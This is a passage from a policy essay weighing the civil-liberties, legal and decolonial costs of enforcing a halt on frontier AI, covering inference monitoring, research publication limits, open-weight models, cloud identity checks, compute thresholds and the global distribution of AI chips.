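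This is a good answer to the claim that registering chip factories inevitably leads to dictatorship. Police searched streets and homes for cocaine because millions of people bought and sold it, whereas a regulator can reach the chip industry through a small number of firms. But Alexander's list of Plan A's chip rules covers factories, buyers, data centers and training, and leaves out the monitoring of inference, which is what the LessWrong reviewer objects to. More than a billion people use AI, and monitoring inference at a small number of firms would reach all of them.

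Part of medicine regulation also resembles the monitoring of AI use. Alexander mentions that pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled substance into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Oregon created its database to help doctors and pharmacists treat patients, and its law required police to get a court order before seeing anyone's records. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records with administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's advance approval. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that the agency needed a warrant, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2017, holding that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement. The ruling gave drug investigators access to records created for medical care on easier terms than the state had promised, without deciding whether the searches violated patients' constitutional rights.

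Network taps for AI could be at least as adaptable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical proposal on MIRI's website, describes its design as "a versatile platform for a wide variety of verification goals". Inspectors could use it to tell inference from training, or to check that a data center runs only approved models for uses not on a blacklist. The engineers want this flexibility because nobody knows exactly what a future agreement will need to verify. A government that wanted to find dissidents or undocumented migrants would also value it, because it could change the blacklist without replacing the equipment.

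Governments sometimes give surveillance powers back, so function creep is not inevitable. Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the program. An international agreement would make such a reversal harder in one respect, because a legislature that ended the monitoring would also be breaking a promise to a rival country, which might assume that the legislature's country had something to hide.

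### What researchers may study and publish

Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research and monitor the people able to do it, whereas Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the idea as letting everyone see what any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. This is much better for free expression, although it would force companies to publish work they now keep secret. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, points out that American courts would have to settle property and constitutional claims, and a company that lost its trade secrets would probably bring such a claim.

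The argument for restrictions is that open publication drives progress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post who wanted penalties for sharing new techniques gave the transformer as the main example. Google researchers published the design, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The commenter would allow only people with a security clearance to learn advanced methods, after an investigation that checked, among other things, that they were not political extremists. Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. If it became politically possible, the commenter would also make it illegal to train as an AI researcher or to teach others.

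A government would judge people's politics before letting them study a branch of mathematics and computer science, which is close to the worst case for a civil libertarian. Few advocates of a halt propose anything so sweeping, but such screening follows from the commenter's fear that a single published method could be enough to build a superintelligence.

An American court dealt with a similar argument in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out independently. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He reasoned that stopping it by mistake would seriously damage free speech, but allowing it by mistake could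 help bring about a nuclear war, which would make the right to publish worthless.

MIRI defends its low limit on training in much the same way, by comparing a mistake that people can correct with one they cannot. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The case shows that a judge may accept a ban on publication when the feared harm is large enough, but that a ban may fail once several people can work out the same idea.

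Bernstein v. United States is the closer precedent for AI because it concerned computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Export rules then classed such software as a munition, so he needed a license. In 1996, a federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Three years later, an appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court supervision.

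The panel's decision never became a lasting precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges and the government then relaxed its rules. But another appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and the panel's objections indicate what judges would look for in a law on AI research. Narrow definitions, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would help such a law survive a challenge. The emergency power in MIRI's treaty text to redraw the boundaries of forbidden research for thirty days would be vulnerable to one. Congress could not avoid the problem by relying on a treaty. In Reid v. Covert (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the limits in the Constitution.

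A government would have a stronger legal case if it restricted experiments but not publication. Laws already forbid some experiments with dangerous pathogens without stopping anyone from writing about biology, and a rule against certain large training runs could work similarly. In machine learning, though, the experiment and the publication can be nearly the same thing, because a researcher who writes a new training method as code has already done much of the work of the experiment. All of this concerns American law, and a Chinese researcher challenging the same restrictions would be far less likely to win in court.

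Enforcing a halt would probably require its own surveillance. Kokotajlo wrote that only Plan S, the long shutdown, had a serious case for being less alarming than Plan A in this respect. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts this, arguing that slowing AI research tenfold, as Plan S envisages, would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", partly because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be fuzzy. Both could be right about different versions of a shutdown, since closing the large data centers would mean less monitoring of ordinary users, but suppressing new ideas would require monitoring anyone who might develop them.

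How much these measures are needed depends on whether new methods require large amounts of compute. Another participant in the launch-post discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress does. That is a rough guess, but if it is close, limits on chips would already slow most research, and limits on speech would add little while doing serious harm to civil liberties. If small groups with few chips can find major improvements, Scher and colleagues have a stronger case for monitoring researchers.

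Secrecy would also make it harder to decide when to lift the halt, since outsiders couldn't examine evidence of safety that was kept secret. Another objection in the launch-post discussion was that if American and Chinese officials shared the secret of a very efficient method, both governments could run it covertly, and neither could be sure the other wasn't doing so.

### AI that people can run themselves

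Anyone who distrusts both companies and governments can now download an open-weight model and run it on their own equipment, where neither a provider nor someone tapping a data center can see their questions. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030.

Alexander calls this "a genuine cost to freedom". He says it is not surveillance, because governments would enforce the ban by telling a few large companies what not to train, and nobody would search people's computers for old models. He also doubts that much would be lost. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may no longer be willing to give one away. Governments might ban open-weight models anyway, since a company cannot add safeguards to a model once people have downloaded it.

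Plan A's substitute is a wider choice of providers, which open research would make possible. It forecasts about ten companies in three to six countries in 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Someone who did not trust an American provider could use one in another country. Alexander is less confident about this than the AI Futures Project. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to publish, and the United States could order foreign companies to block American users.

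Some readers of the LessWrong review also thought the loss was small, because only a few technically skilled and unusually private people run models at home. The reviewer replied that open weights also benefit medium-sized companies, which can run models on servers they physically control, and individuals, who can buy access from small providers that compete on privacy. The reviewer also compared open-weight models to strong encryption, which gives something like herd immunity. When a reasonable number of people encrypt their messages, doing so does not look suspicious, and everyone else can still switch if they come to fear their government.

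The comparison is persuasive up to a point. Encryption protects a message equally well whether a journalist or a shopkeeper sends it, but a private model is useful only if it is reasonably good. Under Plan A, companies would keep improving the models in monitored data centers until 2035. Anyone who kept using a 2030 model for privacy would be at a growing disadvantage, so the group providing the herd immunity would probably shrink.

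One commenter expected competition to fill the gap, because companies in the Plan A world could not compete much on capability and might compete on privacy instead. The commenter also expected European governments that wanted to process state secrets to audit one another's systems. The reviewer doubted that Europe would let foreigners use whatever it built for its own officials. The reviewer also thought open-weight models had a pretty low chance of surviving even without Plan A, but saw no reason to stop defending them.

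Kokotajlo offered to drop the ban on open weights as well, saying that the plan would still work acceptably without it. When another participant objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the project's side replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that defenses built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Few governments would find that reassuring. The privacy argument for open weights is strong, but it has to be weighed against a danger that the project itself takes seriously.

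MIRI's draft restricts research much more than Plan A does, but it might preserve more private use. Because frontier development would stop, the models people already have would not keep falling further behind. The largest private cluster the draft permits, sixteen H100s, has about 1.3 terabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, takes up about 0.7 terabytes, so a newspaper or a law firm could run it without an inspector seeing its questions. That freedom would last only as long as the models already in circulation were safe to leave there. If companies released a more dangerous model before the halt began, the controls on inference that Scher and colleagues anticipate would have to cover private machines too.

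## What digital-rights organizations say about cloud identity checks, licensing and compute thresholds

Cloud providers rent out chips by the hour, so a halt that monitored only chip owners would miss people who train AI models on rented chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI, therefore includes a know-your-customer rule for the cloud. Such rules, familiar from banking, require sellers to identify their customers, keep records and sometimes report them. Under the proposal, cloud providers would log all access and usage under each user's identity for regulators to inspect, and would refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they had not verified.

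Digital-rights organizations seem to have said very little about an enforced halt. They have expressed views on some of its likely components, mostly in disputes about hacking, cloud services and European human-rights protections. The best-documented dispute began in January 2024, when the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Objecting to that rule is not the same as taking a position on a superintelligence treaty.

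### The Commerce Department's proposal

The rule began as a response to hacking. The Record reported that Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers, which gave them domestic internet addresses on networks the National Security Agency may not monitor. In January 2021, shortly after the SolarWinds breach of US government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The plan stalled under President Biden until October 2023, when his executive order on AI added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models.

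*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) identifies three purposes behind the cloud identity-check rule: stopping hackers, preventing Chinese companies from renting chips they could not legally buy, and overseeing powerful AI in general. The rule had thus picked up new purposes before it took effect, a mild form of function creep.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text of the proposed rule. The rule would cover American companies that rent out computing for customers to run their own software, including ordinary virtual servers and free trials. Before opening an account, a provider would have to determine whether the customer was foreign. If so, it would have to collect the customer's legal name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and verify their identity. It would also have to record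 the IP address, date and time each time the customer used the account, and keep all this information for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

If a provider knew of a deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for hacking or disinformation, it would have 15 days to report it. The report would include the customer's personal details, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. The text sets no FLOP threshold and leaves the technical definition of such a model to later guidance.

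Companies that broke the rules risked fines of $250,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. Willful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. The commerce secretary could also bar American providers from serving anyone in a particular country for up to a year at a time after finding that a significant number of people there used or resold American cloud services for hacking.

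That last power would have mattered greatly abroad, because three American companies held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing other countries' work on AI. They suggest that developers could instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another.

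### Customer records without a subpoena

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on privacy and government surveillance, supported the goal of keeping malicious foreign actors off American infrastructure. But CDT (2024) argued that the reports on AI training would force many cloud companies to violate the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which protects the customer records of companies that offer computing or storage to the public. The government needs at least a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address or payment details, and it may need a court order for logs of internet addresses.

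The act has exceptions for consent and emergencies, but an emergency requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a foreign company renting chips does not create that risk. The Commerce Department was relying on a general statute about economic emergencies, which CDT argued cannot override a specific and detailed one.

Salgado and Litt (2024) had pointed out the same conflict a few days earlier in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Neither was an obvious opponent of government access to data, since Robert Litt is a former general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and Richard Salgado worked on computer crime at the Justice Department before running law enforcement and information security at Google.

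CDT listed several lawful ways for the government to get these records, and did not argue that they should be out of its reach. The methods included national security letters, which federal agencies can issue without a judge, and administrative subpoenas like those that drug investigators used in Oregon. These procedures offer fairly modest protection. Still, an official who issues a subpoena has to name a customer or an account, whereas the proposed reports would be automatic and would cover people nobody suspected of anything.

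Congress could remove the statutory objection by amending the 1986 act, and a law implementing a treaty on superintelligence might well do so. The Constitution would not necessarily protect cloud account records if the statute no longer did. In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records their banks kept about them. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Court required a warrant for phone-location records, but it is unclear whether cloud account records would receive the same protection.

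CDT also complained that the definition of a reportable model was far too broad. Many existing models could write code that helped a hacker, and almost any text generator could produce disinformation, so the rule might cover any foreigner training any large model. A clear FLOP threshold, whatever its other faults, would have addressed this complaint.

### Stores of personal data

The identity checks themselves did not conflict with the Stored Communications Act, but CDT thought they threatened the privacy of Americans as well as foreigners. To prove they were American, customers would probably have to show a passport or a green card, because foreign visitors can also hold driver's licenses. Providers would then keep copies to protect themselves in an audit. CDT was especially worried about journalists, dissidents and business people who travel abroad, and asked the department to require providers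 to destroy the documents promptly after checking them.

CDT may have overstated the need for passports. The proposed text counts any person located in the United States as a US person, so a visitor with a driver's license would qualify while in the country. But providers would probably still have asked for some document, because they cannot see where a customer is, and an American internet address is weak evidence when hackers rent servers to get one. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, also expected that identifying foreign customers accurately would mean collecting information from every American customer.

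The Global Network Initiative (GNI, 2024), whose members include technology companies, human-rights groups and academics, raised a broader objection. It questioned the assumption that cybersecurity requires companies to collect and disclose personal information at all. It argued that large stores of customer data would attract government demands and hackers, and that the rule could harm civil-society organizations and marginalized people around the world. For example, an exiled newspaper that rents an American server might have to give its editor's home address to a company that another government could pressure or hack.

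American officials could reply, as Allison and Triolo note, that the rule would initially affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. That is a reasonable defense of the training reports but not of the identity checks, which would apply to anyone abroad who rented a small server. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for the rule, pointed out that other industries already identify their customers. Such a system can work on a large scale, as it does in banking, but it can also produce a lot of reporting. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

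The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) added that the checks would be costly, especially for small firms, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. Cloud companies had argued that sophisticated hackers would use false identities. They had an obvious interest in avoiding the expense, and their argument is weaker for AI training than for hacking, because renting thousands of chips for several weeks under a false name is much harder than renting one server for an afternoon.

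Under the proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an approved program to detect abuse, and voluntary cooperation with law enforcement would count in its favor. An exempt provider might collect fewer passports, but it would have reason to watch its customers' behavior more closely. It would still have to report AI training.

The Commerce Department does not seem to have finished the rule. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, published by a company that sells identity checks, reported that it was still a proposal in May 2026. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which removed the original basis for the training reports, but he left his own 2021 order on foreign cloud customers in place. The department has since turned to export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule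 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they are going to a data center that supplies significant compute to Chinese companies. The 2024 rule never took effect, so no court has had to decide whether CDT was right.

### Identity checks under a halt

A halt could limit identity checks to customers who rent a lot of compute, which would leave people with ordinary websites little to fear. However, many university laboratories and small companies could afford to reach the lower threshold in MIRI's draft, 10^22 operations. One H100 running at full speed would perform that many in about 2,800 hours. At 2025 rental prices of roughly $2 to $3 an hour, this would cost less than $10,000, or perhaps two or three times as much at realistic speeds.

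A customer could also train a model partway with one provider, save it and continue with another. Each provider would see only a small job. Detecting this would require combining records from several providers, including records of customers who had stayed below the threshold with each one. An enforcement agency would therefore have a practical reason to ask for identity checks on smaller customers, even if the law regulated only large training runs.

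Checks on companies can be less intrusive than checks on individuals, such as asking a journalist for a passport. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that methods for enforcing American chip controls could later help monitor international AI agreements. They class enhanced know-your-customer checks as "not invasive". In their version, exporters search corporate filings and other public information for a buyer's hidden links to restricted companies.

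An agreement that used only these checks would avoid most of what CDT objected to, but it would provide less information. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that such checks screen buyers before a sale and cannot monitor what they do afterwards. They propose auditing cloud providers to find out how much compute customers actually receive, and they class these audits as relatively invasive.

### Permission to build and release models

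Under a licensing system, a developer has to wait for permission rather than just report what it is doing. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to consider a government agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. MIRI's draft goes further, because no developer could get permission above its upper limit.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which backed Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the licensing of encryption software in the 1990s, is wary of requiring government permission to develop and release AI models. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) set out the EFF's position for a House subcommittee in June. Guariglia asked Congress to preserve companies' rights to conduct frontier AI research, and to develop and release general models without first asking the government. He said limits on which models companies may release were "neither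 appropriate nor necessary" to deal with the risks of AI.

Guariglia's reasoning depends heavily on the hearing's focus on cybersecurity. He argued that governments can deal with the new security risks by strengthening their own insecure computer systems. He also argued that they should disclose the software flaws they find instead of saving them for espionage, since AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaws.

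This is sensible advice, but his own testimony gives some reason to doubt it would be enough. He said that many government and critical systems take a long time to repair, and that some may be impossible to repair. An advocate of a halt would add that a superintelligence might find ways around any defenses people built.

EFF's concern about government power also extends well beyond licensing. Guariglia argued that people used to have some protection from surveillance because following them took so much work, and that AI removes this protection by combining scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. He asked Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and to reform Section 702, the law under which the National Security Agency obtains private communications from American companies. He did not offer these reforms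 as conditions for a halt, but they would matter a good deal under one, because the same AI tools could search the records that cloud providers and inspectors collected.

Supporters of open-source AI also object that strict rules favor large companies. In October 2023, Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, published a joint statement warning that hasty regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. A company with hundreds of lawyers can absorb the cost of a license application more easily than one with ten employees. A 2025 California law on frontier AI addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations.

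A halt could not make the same exception, since a superintelligence built by a small company would be no safer than one built by Google. In one sense a complete halt would treat companies more equally than licensing, because no company could pay to get around it. But companies that already had the best models could keep selling them, while newcomers could not train competing models.

### What a FLOP threshold misses

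The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A thousand H100s would need almost four months at full speed to do that much work. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but does not need a license. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both exceed MIRI's proposed limit but fall below the European one.

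Negotiators agreed on this threshold only in December 2023. By then, digital-rights groups had been campaigning for years about particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. In November 2021, European Digital Rights, Access Now and more than a hundred other organizations called for a law that would ban uses including remote biometric identification in public places, predictive policing and emotion recognition. Earlier that year, the free-expression group Article 19 had published a report on the harm emotion recognition was doing in China.

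None of these uses requires anything close to 10^25 operations. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, takes about 3 × 10^18 to train. A face-recognition system of similar size could help police identify everyone at a demonstration, and training it would take about three million times less computation than the European threshold. This is a good reason not to treat a FLOP threshold as a general measure of harm. It is a weaker objection to a threshold meant only to prevent superintelligence, and legislators can regulate small systems separately. The EU restricted some uses of AI regardless of how much computation they involve. Access Now and European Digital Rights thought the final restrictions had far too many exceptions for police and migration authorities.

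Lowering the compute threshold to catch harmful small systems would make the surveillance problem worse, because many more researchers and companies would have to report their work. Raising it would reduce reporting but leave more models unsupervised. Digital-rights groups can avoid this tradeoff by asking for laws that regulate uses instead of computation, but such laws would not stop a company from training a superintelligence.

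The organizations also differ in how much government intervention they would accept. The European coalition asked governments to ban some AI systems, whereas EFF wants companies to be free to release general models. CDT would have accepted customer identification if companies recorded less and kept it for less time, while GNI doubted that the government needed to collect the information. A treaty with a high threshold, subpoenas for customer records and prompt destruction of identity documents would meet most of CDT's written objections. The treaty would still require developers to stop or ask permission, which is very hard to reconcile with what EFF told Congress.

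## The decolonial case against control of computing power

Decolonial scholars start from the fact that a cloud customer in Nairobi or Lima has to rent computing power from an American or Chinese company at all, whereas the dispute over identity checks was about what a government could learn about that customer. They trace this dependence to colonial history and argue that when the most powerful countries write the rules, the rules tend to preserve it. Their main texts concern data, labor and international law, so anyone using them to argue against an enforced halt has to add some steps to the argument.

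### Data colonialism, decolonial AI and international law

Data colonialism is the thesis that extracting data from human life continues the colonial taking of land, labor and resources. Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, reject the comparison between data and oil because a record of someone's friendships or daily commute, unlike oil, exists only because a company has arranged to capture it. They think companies now treat everyday life much as colonial powers treated inhabited land, as free for the taking. They see this happening in rich countries too, so their theory does not by itself single out the Global South.

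Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, pay more attention to geography. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They use the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they distinguish metropoles, where power is concentrated, from peripheries, which have less. One of their concerns is exploitation. Many of the people who label training data for low pay live in former colonies, and some companies test risky systems where the law gives people little protection. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain.

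A second concern, "algorithmic dispossession", matters more for a halt. Mohamed and colleagues use the term for regulation that concentrates power, assets or rights in a minority and deprives the majority of them. Regulators can do this without taking anyone's data. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that talk of metropoles and peripheries can reduce the world to "the West and the rest". China and India don't fit that division, since both suffered under foreign empires but now have far more computing power than most countries.

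Third World Approaches to International Law, or TWAIL, is a school of legal scholars who argue that international law helped justify colonial rule and still protects the resulting hierarchy. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) apply this argument to AI in *TWAILing AI Governance*. They point to investment treaties, which protect foreign companies and can discourage African governments from passing data laws that would reduce those companies' profits. World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property also favor the corporations that already own the technology. African governments adopt standards such as the EU's AI Act that they had little part in drafting, much as colonies received legal codes from Europe.

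Effoduh and Mudeyi do call data the new oil, because they want governments to claim it as newly independent states once claimed their minerals. Here they disagree with Couldry and Mejias, because if capturing everyday life is wrong in itself, it is still wrong when a national government does it. Effoduh and Mudeyi object mainly to who controls the data and who profits. They want more AI development in Africa, more cooperation among African states, and a UN treaty that would "actively redistribute authority over AI governance". They therefore do not object to a strong treaty as such.

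### Security through scarcity

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, connect this tradition to control of chips. They mainly dispute the belief that an AI system's danger depends mostly on how much compute its developers used, so that restricting chips is enough to prevent misuse. They point out that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, on small computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading Nvidia data-center chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognize radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A military can build such systems without a large cluster.

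They argue that institutions in the Global North have securitized AI by defining safety in terms of existential risk and keeping up at the frontier. These institutions pursue security by making computing power scarce, which for poorer countries amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". Local developers find it harder to enter the market and have to rent software or infrastructure from abroad. Meanwhile, companies sell states in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America surveillance systems that need little computing power. These systems contribute to excessive policing and help governments suppress dissent.

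Gupta and Reddie were criticizing American controls meant to prevent the use of AI as a weapon, including a short-lived 2025 rule that set compute quotas for many countries. They were not discussing a halt, and they think the United States should encourage frontier AI work. They also acknowledge that writing from the United States shapes their view of security. Their passage on the Global South is brief and gives no example of a laboratory stopped by a compute threshold. Such a case would be hard to find under President Biden's 2023 order, whose reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was far beyond what almost anyone outside the largest companies could afford.

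The charge has more force against MIRI's draft agreement, because its limits are much lower. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens would therefore take about 8 × 10^21 operations, just below the level at which the draft requires approval. Training it on ten times as much text would require approval. Few African languages have even 200 billion tokens of digital text, so developers working only in Yoruba or Swahili would probably run out of text before they reached the limit. Developers who wanted to build a general model to rival the American ones would need approval early on and would then run into the ban. "Enforced underdevelopment" therefore overstates the draft's effect on local-language tools, but it describes the effect on a country that hopes to reach the frontier fairly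 well.

Governments could halt superintelligence and also restrict surveillance exports, so the complaint about those exports, though accurate, is not a reason to reject a halt. It is better evidence of whose dangers get attention first. Mohamed and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Asilomar principles, 2017 guidelines that addressed autonomous weapons and the safety of general AI. They call both issues critical, but say the guidelines failed to recognize that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such risks first.

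### Where the computing power is

A government can most easily enforce its laws on its own territory. It can, for example, require an audit before anyone trains a model in a data center within its borders. Compute governance could therefore help countries that have no large AI companies, provided they host the chips.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) counted the cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centers in one area, where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out AI chips in October 2023. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

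They call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North". Besides the United States and China, fifteen countries qualified, of which they placed only India in the Global South. The thirteen countries in the "Compute South" had only older chips, better suited to running finished models. The rest, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips for rent from these companies. The labels can mislead, as with Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips but belonged to the Compute South because the cloud companies rented out only an older model there.

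Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the census in 2025 for *AI Compute Sovereignty*, adding three European companies. The table compares the first census with the later results, as reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
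| Regions with AI chips in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Regions with AI chips in China | 27 | 22 |
| Regions with AI chips in the European Union | 11 | 27 |
| South American countries with AI chips | 4 | 1 |
| African countries with AI chips | 1 | 1 |

The two columns do not show a reliable trend, because the researchers changed which companies they covered. Only Brazil remains in South America, but that may be because the researchers stopped counting some old chips, not because anyone removed them. In both years, South Africa was the only African country listed.

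Neither census shows how many chips a region contains. The OECD's ongoing version of the count has the same problem because cloud companies do not publish the number. Other measures suggest the gap in capacity is larger than the gap in locations. The World Bank reports that high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers in June 2025. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1%, although they produce 15% of the world's output. Chinese institutions have largely stopped submitting their machines to that ranking, so the true share of the other middle-income countries is probably lower.

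A country can also host a data center without controlling it. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between where the chips are, who owns the data center and who supplied the chips. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies run 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Sherwood News notes that only the United States and China use AI chips from domestic suppliers.

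*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines 775 existing or planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share was 56% by value. These are rough estimates, since the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. The paper concludes that Washington can regulate chips already in other countries through data center operators, and that building a data center at home does not guarantee sovereignty. A decolonial scholar would cite this finding as evidence of dependence.

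It is less clear that control of chips caused this pattern. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think American export rules explain why cloud companies did not offer the newest chips in China, but not why Brazil and Thailand had old ones. Nvidia's chips may reach American customers first and spread later. Or cloud companies may have built their largest clusters near the first big AI developers, and everyone else could send training jobs there without much loss of performance.

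In Africa, electricity is also a serious obstacle. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centers of all kinds in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt, and describes daily blackouts across much of West and Central Africa. Technology companies often choose sites based on how reliable the power is, and removing all chip controls would not make Mali's grid reliable.

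The harm a halt would do to the countries that are behind depends on which explanation is right. If chips are gradually spreading, a halt could interrupt those countries' progress. If the largest clusters stay where they began, the gap will probably last with or without a halt. The count of countries with training chips rose from 17 to 24, which gives some support to the first explanation, but part of the increase may come from the change in method.

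### Taking and withholding

Data colonialism involves extracting data, whereas a halt would withhold computing power. Colonial governments both extracted and withheld. Britain's Iron Act of 1750 encouraged American colonists to ship raw iron to Britain but forbade them to build new steel furnaces or certain kinds of ironworks. The Act enforced underdevelopment by law, which shows that denying people industry can be as colonial as taking their resources.

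The Iron Act, however, left manufacturers in Birmingham free to build what they liked. MIRI's limit on training would apply in California and Beijing too, and American and Chinese companies would suffer the largest immediate losses. The premise that a metropole restricts others for its own profit therefore does not apply very well to a halt that binds everyone. It applies better to export controls, because a government that imposes them can keep building at home.

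The premise about dispossession does apply to a halt, because it concerns a rule's effects, not who meant to profit from it. Even a halt meant only to prevent a catastrophe would protect the leading American and Chinese companies from a newcomer in Lagos. TWAIL's claim about the law also applies, particularly to the version of MIRI's agreement in which the United States and China are initially the only members of the executive council.

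Other countries' dependence would vary with the plan. Under MIRI's draft, a university in Nairobi that could afford sixteen H100s could run an existing open-weight model on them. Under Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, the same university would probably have to rent any newer model from a foreign company. Plan A is harder to defend to a decolonial critic on this point, even though it promises data centers to other countries.

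Inspections would also allow data extraction. If Kenyan hospitals trained a model large enough to need approval under MIRI's companion treaty text, foreign officials could examine medical data that Kenya's government might want to keep under its own control. Plan A's monitoring of AI use would record a great deal of everyday life. Couldry and Mejias's theory applies fairly directly to both, although the purpose would be security rather than profit. Negotiators could reduce the problem by letting local inspectors examine the data, but each power would then have to trust those inspectors.

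### A decolonial argument for a halt

The same tradition also gives reasons to want less AI development. Effoduh and Mudeyi describe Kenyan workers who review graphic material for little pay and suffer severe psychological harm. Both writers also object to mining minerals for AI hardware and to the industry's use of energy and water. *Artificial intelligence colonialism* makes a similar case and adds that data centers in the Global South damage ecosystems that climate change has already weakened.

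Writing in The Wire after India hosted an international AI summit in 2026, the legal scholars Vijay Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui treat data center construction as a form of AI colonialism. They fear that companies facing opposition in rich countries will build in India instead, near Dalit and tribal communities whose objections the authorities often overlook. They say data centers create few permanent jobs, and they criticize India's offer of twenty-year tax holidays. Gupta and Reddie, by contrast, worry that poor countries will be denied infrastructure.

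A halt might reduce these harms. If companies could not train larger models, they would need fewer new chips and fewer people to label data. But MIRI's draft lets companies keep running existing models, so they could still build data centers to serve more customers.

Plan A would probably increase the environmental damage greatly. Its 2032 limit for the United States is 5 billion H100-equivalents, and an H100 draws about 700 watts. At that rate the chips would need 3,500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the whole world today. Chips ten times as efficient would still need 350 gigawatts. The environmental argument therefore supports a halt like MIRI's much better than it supports Plan A.

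Stopping the work would not necessarily help the workers either. Mohamed and colleagues call data labeling a complicated case because it offers income and flexibility but has poor conditions. Effoduh and Mudeyi ask for fair wages, mental-health support and job security. A moderator in Nairobi who lost her job because of a treaty would get none of these unless the treaty also paid for them.

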